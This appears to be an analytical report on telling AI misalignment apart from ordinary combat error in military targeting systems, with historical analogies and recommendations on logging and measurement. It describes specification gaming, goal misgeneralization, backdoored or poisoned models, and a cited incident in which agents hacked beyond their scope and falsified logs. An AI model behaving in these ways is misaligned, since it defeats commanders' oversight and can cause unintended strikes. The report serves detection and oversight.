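# Telling misalignment from ordinary combat error in AI-enabled military systems

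## The four explanations a commander has to tell apart

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to recognize targets in video, merge reports from many sensors, steer unmanned vehicles and recommend strikes. When these systems make mistakes in war, there is nearly always a possible ordinary explanation, such as a poor image, old data, a rushed operator or enemy jamming. AI safety researchers have described another possible cause, misalignment, in which a system may work competently toward an aim that nobody meant to give it. No inquiry on the public record has confirmed such a case on a battlefield, but an inquiry might not be able to, because a misaligned system and one making an ordinary error can recommend the same wrong strike.

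### The systems and the fog around them

Autonomous weapons are the best known of these systems. The US rules for them are in the Department of Defense directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) explains that under this directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further intervention from an operator. Not everyone uses the term this way, and Tan (2026) treats the lack of an agreed meaning as a serious gap now that the Pentagon is pushing AI into weapons (*The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*).

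Decision-support systems leave the attack to people. *AI Decision Support Systems* (Rosen and Anderson-Samways) describes a typical use. Software combines intercepted messages, satellite images and social media posts into a ranked list of targets, each with a confidence level and an estimate of civilian damage. An analyst picks a target and asks for strike options. When the target prepares to move, the analyst asks again, and the software proposes only options already in position. A person authorizes the strike, but chooses among options the software arranged. The directive on autonomous weapons does not cover these systems, although US forces have used them in operations, most recently in Iran.

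AI agents are newer in command and control, the work of directing forces in a mission. An agent receives a goal but no procedure for reaching it. It chooses which sources to query, operates other software, keeps a memory between sessions and may hand parts of the task to other agents. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the Pentagon launched "Agent Network", which is to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and present commanders with options. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV the same month, describes a revised US targeting doctrine that anticipates AI initiating actions while humans monitor. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. Fielding has not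 slowed since. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that an internal memo in December 2026 set near-term deadlines for the proposed command.

All of these systems work in what soldiers call the fog of war, an idea that goes back to the nineteenth-century Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) describes it as uncertainty, time pressure and incomplete knowledge, conditions under which operators may lean more heavily on decision-support tools. *WARBENCH* (2026) tests language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on 136 military scenarios. When the testers withheld intelligence or added conflicting reports, the quality of every model's decisions fell steeply. The models relied on the most basic measures available and kept giving confident recommendations instead of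 becoming more cautious. Fog therefore causes errors and also makes them harder to diagnose, because a model that falls back on one crude measure when reports run short looks much like a model that has learned to prefer that measure.

The fog of war also makes intent hard to judge. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set AI models against each other in simulated nuclear crises, with a rule that sometimes made a move more escalatory than the player had chosen. Such accidents occurred in 86% of matches, and neither side could tell them from deliberate moves. The models were judging opponents, so the result applies only by analogy to a commander judging a friendly system. But the commander is similarly able to see an action without seeing the reason for it.

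### Error, interference, misalignment, adaptation

Ordinary combat error, the explanation that comes to mind first, covers any wrong output that comes from noise, limited ability, stale data, a software fault or a human mistake, with no unintended aim behind it. Browne and Bailey (2025), in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty*, give the example of target-recognition software that excels in clear weather but fails in fog. Data can also go out of date even if nobody has changed the system. Colijn and Podar (2025), in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems*, point out that if uniforms change during a long war, software that learned to recognize the old ones may fail.

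Enemy interference covers jamming, spoofing (the sending of false signals), decoys, inputs crafted to fool the software, and tampering with the system itself. Tampering can happen during development, when an adversary can corrupt the training data to teach a model subtly wrong behavior. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also describe models that behave normally in testing and turn against their operators when a particular trigger appears. Such a model pursues an aim its commanders never intended, so it overlaps with misalignment. It belongs under interference because an enemy planted the aim, which means the enemy has had access to this system and possibly to others.

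Official vocabulary covers both of these explanations. The 2012 version of the US directive listed possible causes of "failure", and the 2023 version repeats the list. The causes quoted by Human Rights Watch and DefenceTalk include human error, supply-chain infiltration, jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. The quoted causes do not include an aim that the system picked up in training. The directive's term for the result, an "unintended engagement", covers force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to hit, whatever the cause.

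Misalignment means that a system consistently pursues an aim other than the one its commanders intended, whether or not it represents the difference. *Off Target* (2026), a working paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, describes two ways misalignment can arise.

One explanation is specification gaming, also called reward hacking, in which the system scores well on the stated measure while defeating its purpose. In one experiment, researchers trained a robotic arm to grasp objects, using the judgments of people who watched through a camera. The arm learned to place itself between the camera and the object so that it appeared to be grasping it. It gained the viewers' approval, which was a proxy (a measurable stand-in) for the real goal, without achieving that goal.

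The other route is goal misgeneralization. The stated measure may be correct, but the intended goal always appears alongside something else in training, so the system can learn to pursue that instead. An agent learned to run obstacle courses in which a coin always lay at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and still ran to the right-hand end. Rosen and Anderson-Samways suggest that, similarly, a military system rewarded for decisions that agree with existing doctrine may do badly against an enemy who fights irregularly.

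The system may also be working correctly. In legitimate adaptation, it changes its recommendations because the facts have changed, and a commander who has not seen the latest report mistakes a correct response for a fault. Stopping the system in that case gives up the adaptability it was bought for.

### What counts as misalignment

The broad definition just given follows CNAS, which calls a system misaligned when it pursues objectives other than those intended. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Google DeepMind, uses the word more narrowly, for a system that knowingly causes harm against its developer's intent. The paper classes harm that the system causes unknowingly as a "mistake", and gives the example of an agent running a power grid that burns out a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs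 maintenance.

A recent incident comes close to the narrow sense. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) cites METR's investigation of a 2026 attack in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, called it a "misalignment incident". One agent had noted that the break-in was outside the intended scope and that other agents were doing it anyway, and concluded that they should continue.

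The boundary is less clear than it looks. Shah and colleagues say they use a very expansive notion of knowing, which includes an "instinctive" bias that the model has learned and cases where training has led it to "honestly believe" that a harmful action is good. Under that definition, many systems with no inner monologue might count as knowing. The broad sense of misalignment is the better starting point for a commander, because a headquarters can observe which way a system's recommendations lean long before anyone can establish what the system registered about its orders. Knowing misalignment is then a special case, with the added difficulty that the system may conceal its aim.

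Großmann argues that misalignment cannot be inferred from outcomes alone, an objection that applies to either definition. An aligned system may do harm by accident, and a misaligned one may happen to do none. Nobody can observe an intention directly, and the word "intention" may refer to an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or a result the user would have endorsed. Almost any harm can therefore be redescribed afterwards as something the user did not intend, and misalignment becomes "a catch-all explanation for failure" instead of a testable property.

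The military literature shows that the worry is justified. Browne and Bailey define alignment as the consistency of a system's objectives, behavior and outputs with the goals, ethical constraints and rules of engagement that commanders set. This is close to what an officer would want the word to mean, but including outputs makes misalignment too broad a category. Software that misreads a map and recommends a strike inside a no-strike zone would count as misaligned even though it has no aim of its own. Colijn and Podar's illustration of goal misgeneralization has the same problem. A drone ordered to track enemy movements begins to follow aid convoys. It may have learned a different goal, or it may just be unable to tell one column of trucks from another, and the example doesn't include enough detail to determine which.

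The intention against which a system is to be judged must be fixed independently of the event, which in practice means writing it down beforehand. This is a requirement on commanders as well as engineers. Großmann compares it to negligence law, which judges an act by what a person could have known at the time, not by how things turned out. For a targeting tool, "find the best targets" is too vague. The record would have to state what makes one target better than another, which considerations must not count, and who may change the order of priority. Intent also shifts during a campaign, so each revision needs a date and time. Otherwise an inquiry could judge the system's recommendations against orders issued after them.

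Großmann goes much further and claims that human values offer no single, stable goal for alignment. That claim applies less in a headquarters, because he allows that people can specify a goal explicitly for narrow tasks, for instance by limiting an agent to approved actions. Ranking targets for one operation is a narrow task, at least compared with serving human values in general.

### Why the cause matters

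CNAS argues that withdrawing a system after a bad strike, improving it and sending it back is the wrong remedy for misalignment. A more capable version of an inept system will do better, but a more capable version of a system that has learned to go after the wrong targets may only become better at finding them. Consistent with the point about inept systems, Shah and colleagues list improving the AI's capabilities first among four remedies for mistakes. A commander who misdiagnoses misalignment as ineptitude is therefore likely to order an upgrade that makes matters worse.

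CNAS also argues that a misaligned system's errors are more likely to compound. An unreliable system may blunder one day and recover the next, while a misaligned one may take sustained, mutually reinforcing steps toward the wrong objective and is more likely to work against attempts at correction. In CNAS's logistics example, an imperfect supply algorithm wastes some effort, while a misaligned one may open a systematic vulnerability by consistently optimizing for the wrong thing. The argument is based on how such systems learn and is supported by laboratory findings, but it does not rest on measurements from any fielded military system. A miscalibrated gunsight or an outdated map will also push every shot the same way without having an objective, so errors that accumulate in one direction (statistical bias, as opposed to variance) are a reason to suspect misalignment but do not prove it.

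A clean test record does not rule out misalignment. A system with the wrong aim may still behave correctly in testing, as happened while the coin was still on the right, and go wrong only in new conditions. CNAS notes that conflict creates unusually many new conditions. Misalignment would therefore tend to surface just when fog, haste and enemy action are also causing the most ordinary errors.

The hardest pair to separate may be misalignment and legitimate adaptation. In a short invented story titled "Initiative or insubordination", Richard and colleagues describe an AI agent that coordinates a campaign across the strategic, operational and tactical levels. It turns high-level direction into specific guidance, allocates resources, and adjusts priorities as the situation changes, all without waiting to be asked. When the agent reorders the priorities, it may have done so because new intelligence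 justified the change or because it misread what the commander wants, and the output is the same in both cases.

Richard and colleagues connect this to the distinction between command, which sets intent and starting conditions, and control, which modifies those conditions as events unfold. Reordering priorities is control, so the agent has acquired decision rights that no one deliberately gave it. The ambiguity spreads as a change at one level triggers new tasks at the levels below. Each task looks reasonable given the order above it, but the commander can no longer tell which assumptions are shaping the operation as a whole. The story does not show how often this happens, but it is based on a review of 240 documented testing practices. Richard and colleagues conclude that current practice has no criterion for detecting a drift in goals. The measures researchers have proposed are early and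 not standardized. If the two cases cannot be told apart from the output, the evidence has to come from what the agent had received before it made the change and from an examination of why it acted, which researchers call model forensics.

### An invented example, and what each explanation predicts

In a hypothetical case, a headquarters uses a decision-support system that makes 200 target recommendations a day. The commander wants targets ranked by military effect. The developers had no direct measure of military effect, so they trained the system on past strikes and counted a strike as a success when video confirmed it. The system has learned to prefer targets that can be filmed. Rosen and Anderson-Samways mention that specification gaming could produce almost the same fault, with a system learning to rank easily confirmed, lower-value targets above high-value ones.

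The preference did no harm in much of the training data, because a tank burning in an open field is both a military loss and good footage. It does harm when the enemy moves a command post into a cellar, or fuel into a covered warehouse, because the system then ranks these targets below trucks on open roads. Every truck may be a lawful target, correctly identified, so no single recommendation looks like an error. A better camera or image classifier would make the problem worse, because the system would predict more accurately which strikes will show up on film.

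When a staff officer notices that the command post has dropped to a low rank, there are four possible explanations. The intelligence on the cellar may have been thin, so the system rated it low, which is ordinary error. The enemy may have parked decoy trucks on the roads to draw fire. The system may favor targets it can film. Or a fresh report may show that the trucks are carrying ammunition to an imminent attack, in which case the new ranking is right.

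One day's list cannot decide between the explanations, but they predict different results from a wider investigation. The table lists these predictions, which follow from the definitions. They are tendencies, with some important exceptions. Two systems that use the same stale database will make the same errors, so comparison with a second system is informative only if it has separate data and training. Correction can also mislead. CNAS reports an Anthropic experiment in which models given standard safety training appeared aligned on prompts resembling the training but remained misaligned on other tasks. In the ranking example, officers who manually move the cellar back up the list may teach the system to rank cellars higher without changing where it ranks the covered warehouse.

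| Explanation | Where the errors cluster | Whether other systems share them | Whether they persist on clean inputs | How they respond to correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary combat error | Around poor conditions: bad weather, missing reports, old data, overloaded operators. Pure noise scatters | Yes, if the systems use the same faulty sensor or database; otherwise mostly not | No, if noise or stale data caused them; yes, if the cause is a software fault or limited ability | Fresh data, repairs or a more capable system reduce them |
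| Enemy interference | Where and when the enemy can reach the system, or wherever a planted trigger appears | Yes, among systems exposed to the same signals or decoys; a tampered model shares them only with its copies | No for jamming, spoofing and decoys; yes for tampering, if the trigger is present | They stop when the enemy loses access, and may return in a new form |
| Misalignment | Where the proxy and the intended goal diverge, and in the proxy's favor (filmable over unfilmable targets) | Yes, among systems trained on the same measure; a system trained on a different one should not lean the same way | Yes | Better inputs leave them in place and more capability may worsen them; retraining may cure only the cases it covers |
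| Legitimate adaptation | Apparent errors follow the arrival of new information and fit the written intent | Yes, other systems and human analysts with the same information should move the same way | Yes, while the new information is among the inputs; without it the old ranking returns | The ranking changes again when the commander restates priorities or the information changes |

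## Systematic faults mistaken for combat failings in past wars

The predictions in the table help only if someone collects a system's errors and compares them. In war, each error usually has a ready, ordinary explanation, so people may see no need to do this. Three well-documented cases, none involving AI, show how long a steady fault can last in those conditions. They are the US Mark 14 torpedo, the German navy's Enigma cipher machine, and Stuxnet, the malicious software that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Stuxnet was sabotage outside a declared war, but the plant's machines broke down so often that, as in combat, the faults it caused could pass for ordinary ones.

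### The Mark 14 torpedo

US submarines entered the Second World War in December 1941 with a torpedo that had three separate faults. It ran about ten feet too deep. Its magnetic exploder, designed to set off the warhead beneath a ship's keel, often fired too early or not at all. Its contact exploder, the backup for a direct hit, often failed when the torpedo struck squarely.

According to a history published by the Naval Submarine League, an American submariners' association, each fault obscured the next. When a torpedo passed far below a ship without exploding, the captain could suspect his aim or the magnetic exploder. After the depth was corrected, torpedoes still exploded early, which made it hard to tell whether the contact exploder worked. Meanwhile, crews took the blame, and the League's *A New Perspective* describes marks on captains' records for apparent misses. It concludes that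 the navy probably lost competent commanders.

Combat reports were a poor measure of the Mark 14 torpedo's effectiveness. According to Defense Media Network's *The Mark 14 Torpedo Scandal*, submarines fired 1,442 torpedoes in 1942 and claimed to have sunk 211 ships, but Japanese records examined after the war supported only 109. The claims made the torpedo look almost twice as effective as it was.

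The depth fault came out first. The Naval Torpedo Station at Newport, Rhode Island, which designed, built and tested the torpedo, had seen signs in October 1941 that it ran four feet too deep, but did not tell the submarine commands. On June 20, 1942, Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded submarines in the southwest Pacific, had a fishing net hung in Frenchman's Bay, Australia, and ordered a submarine to fire at it from 850 yards. He did not have the approval of the Bureau of Ordnance, the navy's weapons office, and took some risk with his career. According to the online database WW2DB, a torpedo set for 10 feet went through the net at 25. The Bureau objected to the method, so Lockwood repeated the test on July 18 with four more torpedoes set for 10 feet. One missed the net and the other three pierced it at 21 feet. The Bureau conceded a ten-foot error on August 1, almost eight months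 into the war.

Newport had missed most of the error because its depth recorder shared it. The torpedo measured its depth by water pressure at a port near its tail. Water flowing past a fast torpedo lowers the pressure there, so the depth gear registered too shallow a depth and steered the torpedo down. Newport's recorder also worked by pressure, and it sat at a point where the flow lowered its reading by almost the same amount, so the two devices agreed. Lowering the recorder into still water would not have revealed the problem, because the effect appears only in motion and grows with the square of the speed. Firing a torpedo through a net avoids the problem because the hole shows its depth without a pressure reading.

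The fault in the magnetic exploder took longer to resolve. The exploder responded to changes in the horizontal part of the Earth's magnetic field near a ship, so it could work well at Newport's latitude and badly near the equator. The Bureau first denied the problem and then issued complicated settings for different latitudes. One captain had switched the device off on his first war patrol and got into trouble for it. Eighteen months later, on June 24, 1943, Admiral Chester Nimitz ordered his Pacific submarines to do the same. The next day, according to Naval Submarine League records, the Bureau asked him why. Submarines in the southwest Pacific, by then under an admiral who had helped develop the exploder, kept using it for at least another five months.

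With the magnetic exploder off, the duds were unmistakable. In July 1943 the submarine USS Tinosa fired eight torpedoes (nine in other accounts) at a large, stopped tanker from 850 yards and at a right angle, and none exploded. Because the target was close and stationary, neither the crew's aim nor the enemy's maneuvers could explain the result.

Lockwood, now commanding the Pacific Fleet's submarines, then ran tests. Crews fired two live torpedoes at underwater cliffs in Hawaii, and one failed to explode. When they took it apart, they found the firing pin had moved but had not struck hard enough. They then dropped ten dummy warheads with working exploders from 90 feet onto a steel plate, and seven failed. The mechanism had worked in an earlier torpedo at 33.5 knots, but at the Mark 14's 46.3 knots the forces of a square hit nearly doubled and bent the guide pins. Glancing hits set off the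 exploder more often, so the recommended square hit was the most likely to fail. The first submarine with a full load of modified torpedoes sailed on September 30, 1943, almost 22 months after the United States entered the war.

Newport had reasons to blame the crews. It had held a monopoly on torpedo development and production since 1923, and worked so secretly that some submariners did not fully understand their own torpedoes. A torpedo cost about $10,000, roughly the price of a fighter aircraft without its engine, so the station avoided tests that might destroy one. Its staff saw themselves as the experts and met complaints with denial. The Bureau responded promptly once Lockwood's men had diagnosed the fault in the contact exploder, but by then the men had already designed and fitted their own repair.

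### The German inquiries into Enigma

The German navy used Enigma to encrypt its orders to U-boats, its submarines, but Allied codebreakers could read those orders for much of the war. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* (2014) cites the many precautions the Germans took as evidence that they suspected this, contrary to popular accounts. Admiral Karl Dönitz, who commanded the U-boats, raised the question of whether Enigma was compromised several times.

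Dönitz first worried about the security of the U-boat cipher in April 1941, apparently without cause. On May 9 the British captured an Enigma machine from the submarine U-110, and they also took cipher documents from German weather ships. By September they were reading U-boat messages 41 hours after transmission, and by October the delay was down to 26 hours. An inquiry that found the cipher secure in April would have been correct at the time, but its finding would have been out of date within weeks.

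In September Dönitz noticed that convoys were slipping past his patrol lines. Then a British submarine surprised two U-boats at a remote refueling point in the Cape Verde Islands, and he told the Naval War Staff that either someone had broken the ciphers or someone had committed treason. The staff delivered its report on October 24. A digest of an article by the historian Timothy Mulligan, published by the Naval Submarine League, describes how the staff took four incidents and looked for the most probable source of each:

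- A British message had described U-boats heading into the South Atlantic surprisingly well. The boats had used their radios west of Spain, and one had sunk a tanker on the way.
- The British submarine at the refueling point was alone, which hardly suggested a trap. It was probably checking likely meeting places.
- The British claimed to have captured another submarine, U-570, intact. Its crew had presumably had time to destroy the most important code books.
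- A British order routing ships in mid-Atlantic seemed to reflect knowledge of the U-boat patrols. Sightings, air reconnaissance and direction-finding, which locates a ship by its radio signals, could account for it.

Each answer was reasonable, and direction-finding did locate U-boats. But because the staff settled the incidents one at a time, they never had to ask how likely it was that four incidents within a few weeks would each have a separate explanation. All 15 Allied convoys that month evaded the patrol lines. Although the navy did not accept that the old cipher had failed, the staff did recommend restricting access to a new one, Triton, which the Allies then could not read for about a year.

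After the Allies broke Triton in December 1942, Dönitz asked again in February 1943 whether the ciphers were safe. The staff again judged that they were and suspected Allied radar instead. In August, a Swiss-American in the US Navy Department warned German intelligence that the Allies were reading every order to the U-boats. The naval security analysts thought it impossible that the Allies were reading the traffic continuously and suspected captured key lists, so they ordered a keyword that altered the existing machine settings. *Naval Enigma compromise and the spy in the United States* quotes an Allied history according to which codebreakers who held the day's key had to try only 8 arrangements of the wheels and 26 sets of plugboard connections, against 336 arrangements and 140 million million sets for an unknown key. The keyword was therefore a weak remedy even against a captured key list,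 and it did nothing to stop people who could work out keys for themselves. Continued losses should have counted against the theory of captured keys.

The Americans could watch the German search for other explanations as it happened. *German Naval Communication Intelligence*, a history by the US Navy's codebreaking office, OP-20-G, describes a constant flow of messages about Allied location devices. When U-boats reported strange underwater sounds, the Germans tried to classify each one as new sonar, a search buoy, a bluff or marine life.

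The navy's communications service was responsible for the ciphers and also judged whether they were safe. German army codebreakers were more suspicious. *Der Fall Wicher*, a paper by the US National Security Agency, recounts how cryptanalysts from the German high command questioned captured Polish codebreakers, who maintained that they had broken Enigma before the war. A desk study finally changed the navy analysts' minds. In late 1944 one of them, Hans-Joachim Frowein, showed that an enemy could solve the four-wheel Enigma from 25 letters of guessed text. This was three years after the first inquiry and long after the U-boats had lost the battle for the Atlantic.

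### Stuxnet and the centrifuges

Iran's IR-1 centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, were an old and fragile design. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) cites officials who put normal failures at up to 10% a year. The protection system at Natanz closed valves around any malfunctioning centrifuge so that the rest could keep running. Failed centrifuges showed as grey dots on the control-room screens. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) notes that the dots even appear in official press photographs from 2008.

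The first known version of Stuxnet raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and played them in a loop, so that operators saw normal readings and no alarms went off. It also monitored the centrifuges during an attack, apparently to limit the damage. Langner argues that wrecking hundreds of centrifuges at once would have exposed the attack, because Iranian engineers could easily have found the cause afterwards. If rotors were weakened and failed prematurely, perhaps days later, the failures would look like the usual breakdowns.

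A later version, from 2009, changed the rotor speed instead, raising it from 63,000 to as much as 84,600 revolutions a minute for fifteen minutes. About a month later, it slowed the rotors almost to a stop before bringing them back up to speed. Any screen showing rotor speeds would have kept displaying the last values from before the attack. Engineers who inspected the industrial controllers would have found nothing wrong, according to Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier*, because Stuxnet hid its changes to the controllers' code.

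In late 2009 or early 2010 Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, more than a tenth of those installed. Albright and colleagues considered whether a batch had been badly made or assembled, but that would not explain why the centrifuges ran for so long before failing. Iranian officials later acknowledged a cyberattack and played down its effects. Albright and colleagues could not establish when the plant's engineers began to suspect an attack.

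Outsiders discovered the malware. VirusBlokAda, a small antivirus company in Belarus, reported it in June 2010, and by August Symantec had found that it could hide code on industrial controllers. An unidentified person had submitted a sample of the earlier version to a virus-scanning service in 2007, but no antivirus company understood it. Langner thinks that version might never have been discovered if the attackers had not released the later one, which was much easier to spot.

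Investigators who find a hidden fault may still be unable to tell which past failures it caused. Analysts could tell from Stuxnet's code what its makers had tried to do, but not which centrifuges it had broken. Langner cautions that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the problems inspectors recorded in 2009 could have had a completely different cause.

### Why combat reports were not enough

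In all three cases, the hidden cause added to a kind of failure that was already common. Even without it, captains missed, radar found U-boats and centrifuges broke. No single report could show which failures were the extra ones, and more reports of the same kind did little to help. Evidence from outside operations settled the matter. The net, the steel plate and Frowein's calculation did not depend on what the enemy or the crew did, and VirusBlokAda had no stake in how the plant explained its breakdowns. For an AI system, the nearest equivalent to the net may be replay, in which investigators rerun a copy of the system on recorded inputs.

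A test can also share the fault it is meant to detect, as Newport's depth recorder did. In the ranking example, this would happen if the headquarters judged its target list by how many strikes video confirms. That measure distorted the list in the first place, so the results would look excellent. The headquarters would need some other measure of military effect, such as intercepted enemy reports of losses.

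### Where the analogy breaks down

None of these machines had learned a goal. The torpedo's depth gear comes closest, since it steered by a pressure reading that stood in for depth, and a more precise gear would only have held the wrong depth more exactly. But engineers had chosen where to take that reading, and someone who understood the flow of water could have found the mistake in the drawings. Design drawings don't show a proxy learned in training. The depth error also showed up in any fast shot at a net, whereas the agent in the coin experiment showed its fault only after the researchers moved the coin, and testers of a military system have to guess what to change. In this respect a fixed software error, such as the clock fault in US Patriot missile batteries in 1991, is closer to the torpedo's fault than to misalignment.

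In the Enigma and Stuxnet cases, a human enemy was also working to stay hidden. Mulligan's digest does not rule out that the British themselves supplied the report that reassured Dönitz about U-570's code books. Because these cases involved enemy interference, they are most relevant to a system that conceals its aim. The Mark 14 torpedo is the better guide to misalignment without concealment, because nobody was disguising its faults and the navy still needed almost two years to find and correct them.

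These cases are also famous because they went badly. The British navy quickly gave up on its own magnetic exploders. The German navy had almost the same torpedo faults as the Americans, and court-martialed four senior officers over them. After heavy convoy losses in March 1943, the Allies examined their own naval cipher, correctly concluded that the Germans were reading it, and had revised it by June. Quick recoveries attract less attention, and faults that nobody found leave no history. The three famous cases can show that a long delay is possible, but not how long delays usually last.

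A consistent bias could also be detected much sooner today. In just over a week, the system in the ranking example makes as many recommendations as the number of torpedoes US submarines fired in all of 1942. But someone would have to check those recommendations against the commander's intent. A captain could at least see the target still afloat when a torpedo failed, but if the system ranks a command post too low for anyone to strike it, there is no failed strike to report.

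## The records and error rates needed before an anomaly can be judged

If the system in the ranking example places a command post so low that nobody strikes it, the ranked list may be the only evidence, and a headquarters that keeps only strike reports will have nothing to examine. The headquarters also needs to know how much a target's rank normally varies to tell a strange ranking from a normal one. Staff have to start collecting both kinds of information before the first suspicious event, because neither is easy to reconstruct afterwards.

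### What to record

A log of inputs and outputs may be enough for simple software, but an AI agent takes many steps in between. Richard and colleagues argue that testers should judge the whole sequence, which they call a trajectory. A final answer can look acceptable even if one step was unsafe. The table lists the records an investigator would need to rebuild a trajectory and judge its result.

| Record | What it lets an investigator do | What jamming or loss of the platform costs |
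|---|---|---|
| Inputs as received, with source and time | Check whether the data were poor, old or false, and run the system on them again | Jamming may leave headquarters with partial copies; raw sensor data held only on board go down with the platform |
| Model version, prompts and settings | Rebuild the system as it stood, and see whether an update came before the change in behavior | Little if headquarters keeps a copy, though it may not know whether the last update arrived |
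| Retained memory | Test whether something the system had stored changed its recommendation | Everything stored since the last copy |
| Tool calls and their results | See which sources and software the system chose, and what came back | The steps it took while out of contact |
| Operator actions, including refusals | Separate the system's choice from the human's | Little for a remote operator; a crew's actions may be lost with its vehicle |
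| Later ground truth | Decide whether the recommendation was wrong | The platform may also have been the camera that would have filmed the result |

Inputs need particular care because an agent picks many of them itself. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that maintains a picture of the sea around a group of warships and decides which sensors to query. If it consults different sensors in bad weather, a tester who changes the weather also changes the inputs, and cannot easily tell which change altered the result. A log of each input's source and time helps to separate the two effects but does not prove cause.

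Approvals are weak evidence on their own, because approval rates rise both when a system becomes more reliable and when approval becomes routine. Richard and colleagues therefore want units to record each refusal and the reason for it. In the ranking example, an officer who rejects a truck and asks for the command post instead has documented one instance of the suspected fault.

With a full set of records, investigators can replay an episode by giving the system the recorded responses instead of live ones. The replay covers only the exchanges that the recording software captured, so it reproduces the recorded configuration, not the whole deployed system. The agent must also be unable to alter the recordings, because agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified logs.

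A platform can store its logs while an enemy jams the link and send them later, but the logs are lost if the enemy destroys the platform first. These losses also distort the error rate, because they happen mostly where the enemy is strongest. Suppose a system flies 800 quiet missions with errors in 5% of them and 200 heavily contested missions with errors in 30%. Its true error rate is 10%. If half the contested missions leave no log, the surviving logs show 70 errors in 900 missions, or 7.8%. A headquarters should therefore count its missing logs and record where and when it lost them.

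Reliable information about a strike's casualties often becomes available late, and sometimes the parties never agree on what happened. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) covers two 2025 attacks in Yemen that the Defense Department acknowledged in a report made public only in August 2026. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that US Africa Command confirmed bombing the area in Somalia on November 14 and 15, 2025, but found too little evidence to connect the strikes to reports of 10 to 12 civilian deaths. A monitoring network led by the UN refugee agency recorded 12 deaths there from November 16 to 18, but its data combine deaths from airstrikes and ground fighting and cannot show who caused each one.

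### Measuring ordinary error

A language model may answer the same question differently each time, even under settings that users expect to make its answers repeatable. In an agent, each step affects the next, so small differences can grow. Richard and colleagues describe two staffs who give the same planning problem to the same system and get different plans, though neither has made a mistake.

Testers can measure this variation by running the system many times on the same task while holding the model version, configuration, tools and starting memory fixed. The spread of the results gives what Richard and colleagues call the variance floor. Testers cannot distinguish a change smaller than this from the system's normal variation. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that, for seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents, the reported effects were smaller than the run-to-run noise.

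Suppose the headquarters in the ranking example runs one day's inputs 40 times, and the command post ranks between 6th and 14th in 38 of the runs. If it ranks 12th the next day on similar intelligence, that is within the normal variation. A rank of 60th would need an explanation, although the variance floor doesn't show the cause.

A system can have a low variance floor and still have a high error rate. If it ranks the command post 60th in all 40 runs, it is consistent but may be wrong every time. To measure error, testers need many different tasks with known right answers. For a ranking, those answers have to come from the commander's written intent, not from video confirmation.

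The baseline error rate also has to be measured separately for each set of conditions. If a system errs rarely in clear weather and often in fog, its average error rate will be wrong for both. Three kinds of weather, three kinds of terrain, and jamming on or off make 18 combinations. If the true error rate is 10%, a sample of 100 independent tasks will usually give an estimate within about 6 percentage points, and a sample of 400 within about 3. Measuring all 18 combinations to within about 3 points would take 7,200 tasks, each with an answer that somebody has checked.

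The system makes that many recommendations in 36 days, but they will not be spread evenly across the combinations, because the weather and the enemy's actions affect which combinations occur. The calculation also assumes that tasks are independent. Richard and colleagues warn that when errors are correlated, as they may be in a system that carries information from one task to the next, an estimate can look more precise than it is. A consistent bias takes longer to detect when the baseline is poorly measured.

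### How a baseline goes out of date

Military testing usually assumes that a test result stays valid until someone declares a change to the system. Richard and colleagues call this assumption evidence currency, and argue that it fails for an agent with persistent memory. In one of their invented cases, the system that maintains the maritime picture carries it over from one watch to the next without marking which parts are sensor observations and which are its own inferences. These inferences then influence its later behavior. Since nobody has changed the software, current practice does not prompt a new test, and the configuration records still describe the system that the testers approved.

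The same thing could happen in the ranking example if the system kept notes on earlier strikes. It would collect many notes about confirmed hits on trucks and few about hits on cellars, and might rank cellars lower each week. Erasing the notes would return the system to the state in which it was tested, but would also remove useful knowledge of the campaign.

One proposed remedy is to keep a frozen copy of the system as it was certified and regularly run it on a sample of live inputs. If the copy and the fielded system disagree, the fielded system's accumulated memory has probably changed its behavior. The change may be legitimate, since the memory could contain the commander's latest priorities. Agreement is even less conclusive, because both systems contain any proxy learned in training and so could share a fault, just as the Mark 14 torpedo and Newport's depth recorder shared one.

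Software can also monitor a system's behavior continuously by comparing recent actions with a baseline that updates itself. Richard and colleagues point out that this comparison can miss slow deterioration because the baseline shifts along with it. If cellars drop one place in a ranking each week, each week's ranking looks much like the last. They recommend also comparing behavior with a fixed baseline.

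Little of this seems to be in use. To trace a change in behavior to a particular memory, investigators need a record of where the memory came from, made when the system stored it. Deployed systems rarely seem to keep one. The monitoring methods used in health care, finance and industry mostly check for changes in the incoming data or a delayed fall in performance. Regression tests, which check that an update has not broken anything, are tied to software releases. Richard and colleagues found no established way to measure a new baseline when behavior changes without a release, and no agreed threshold for how much change should require a new test. Their evidence comes mainly from public US, British and NATO documents, so classified programs may be further along.

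### Published error rates for Maven

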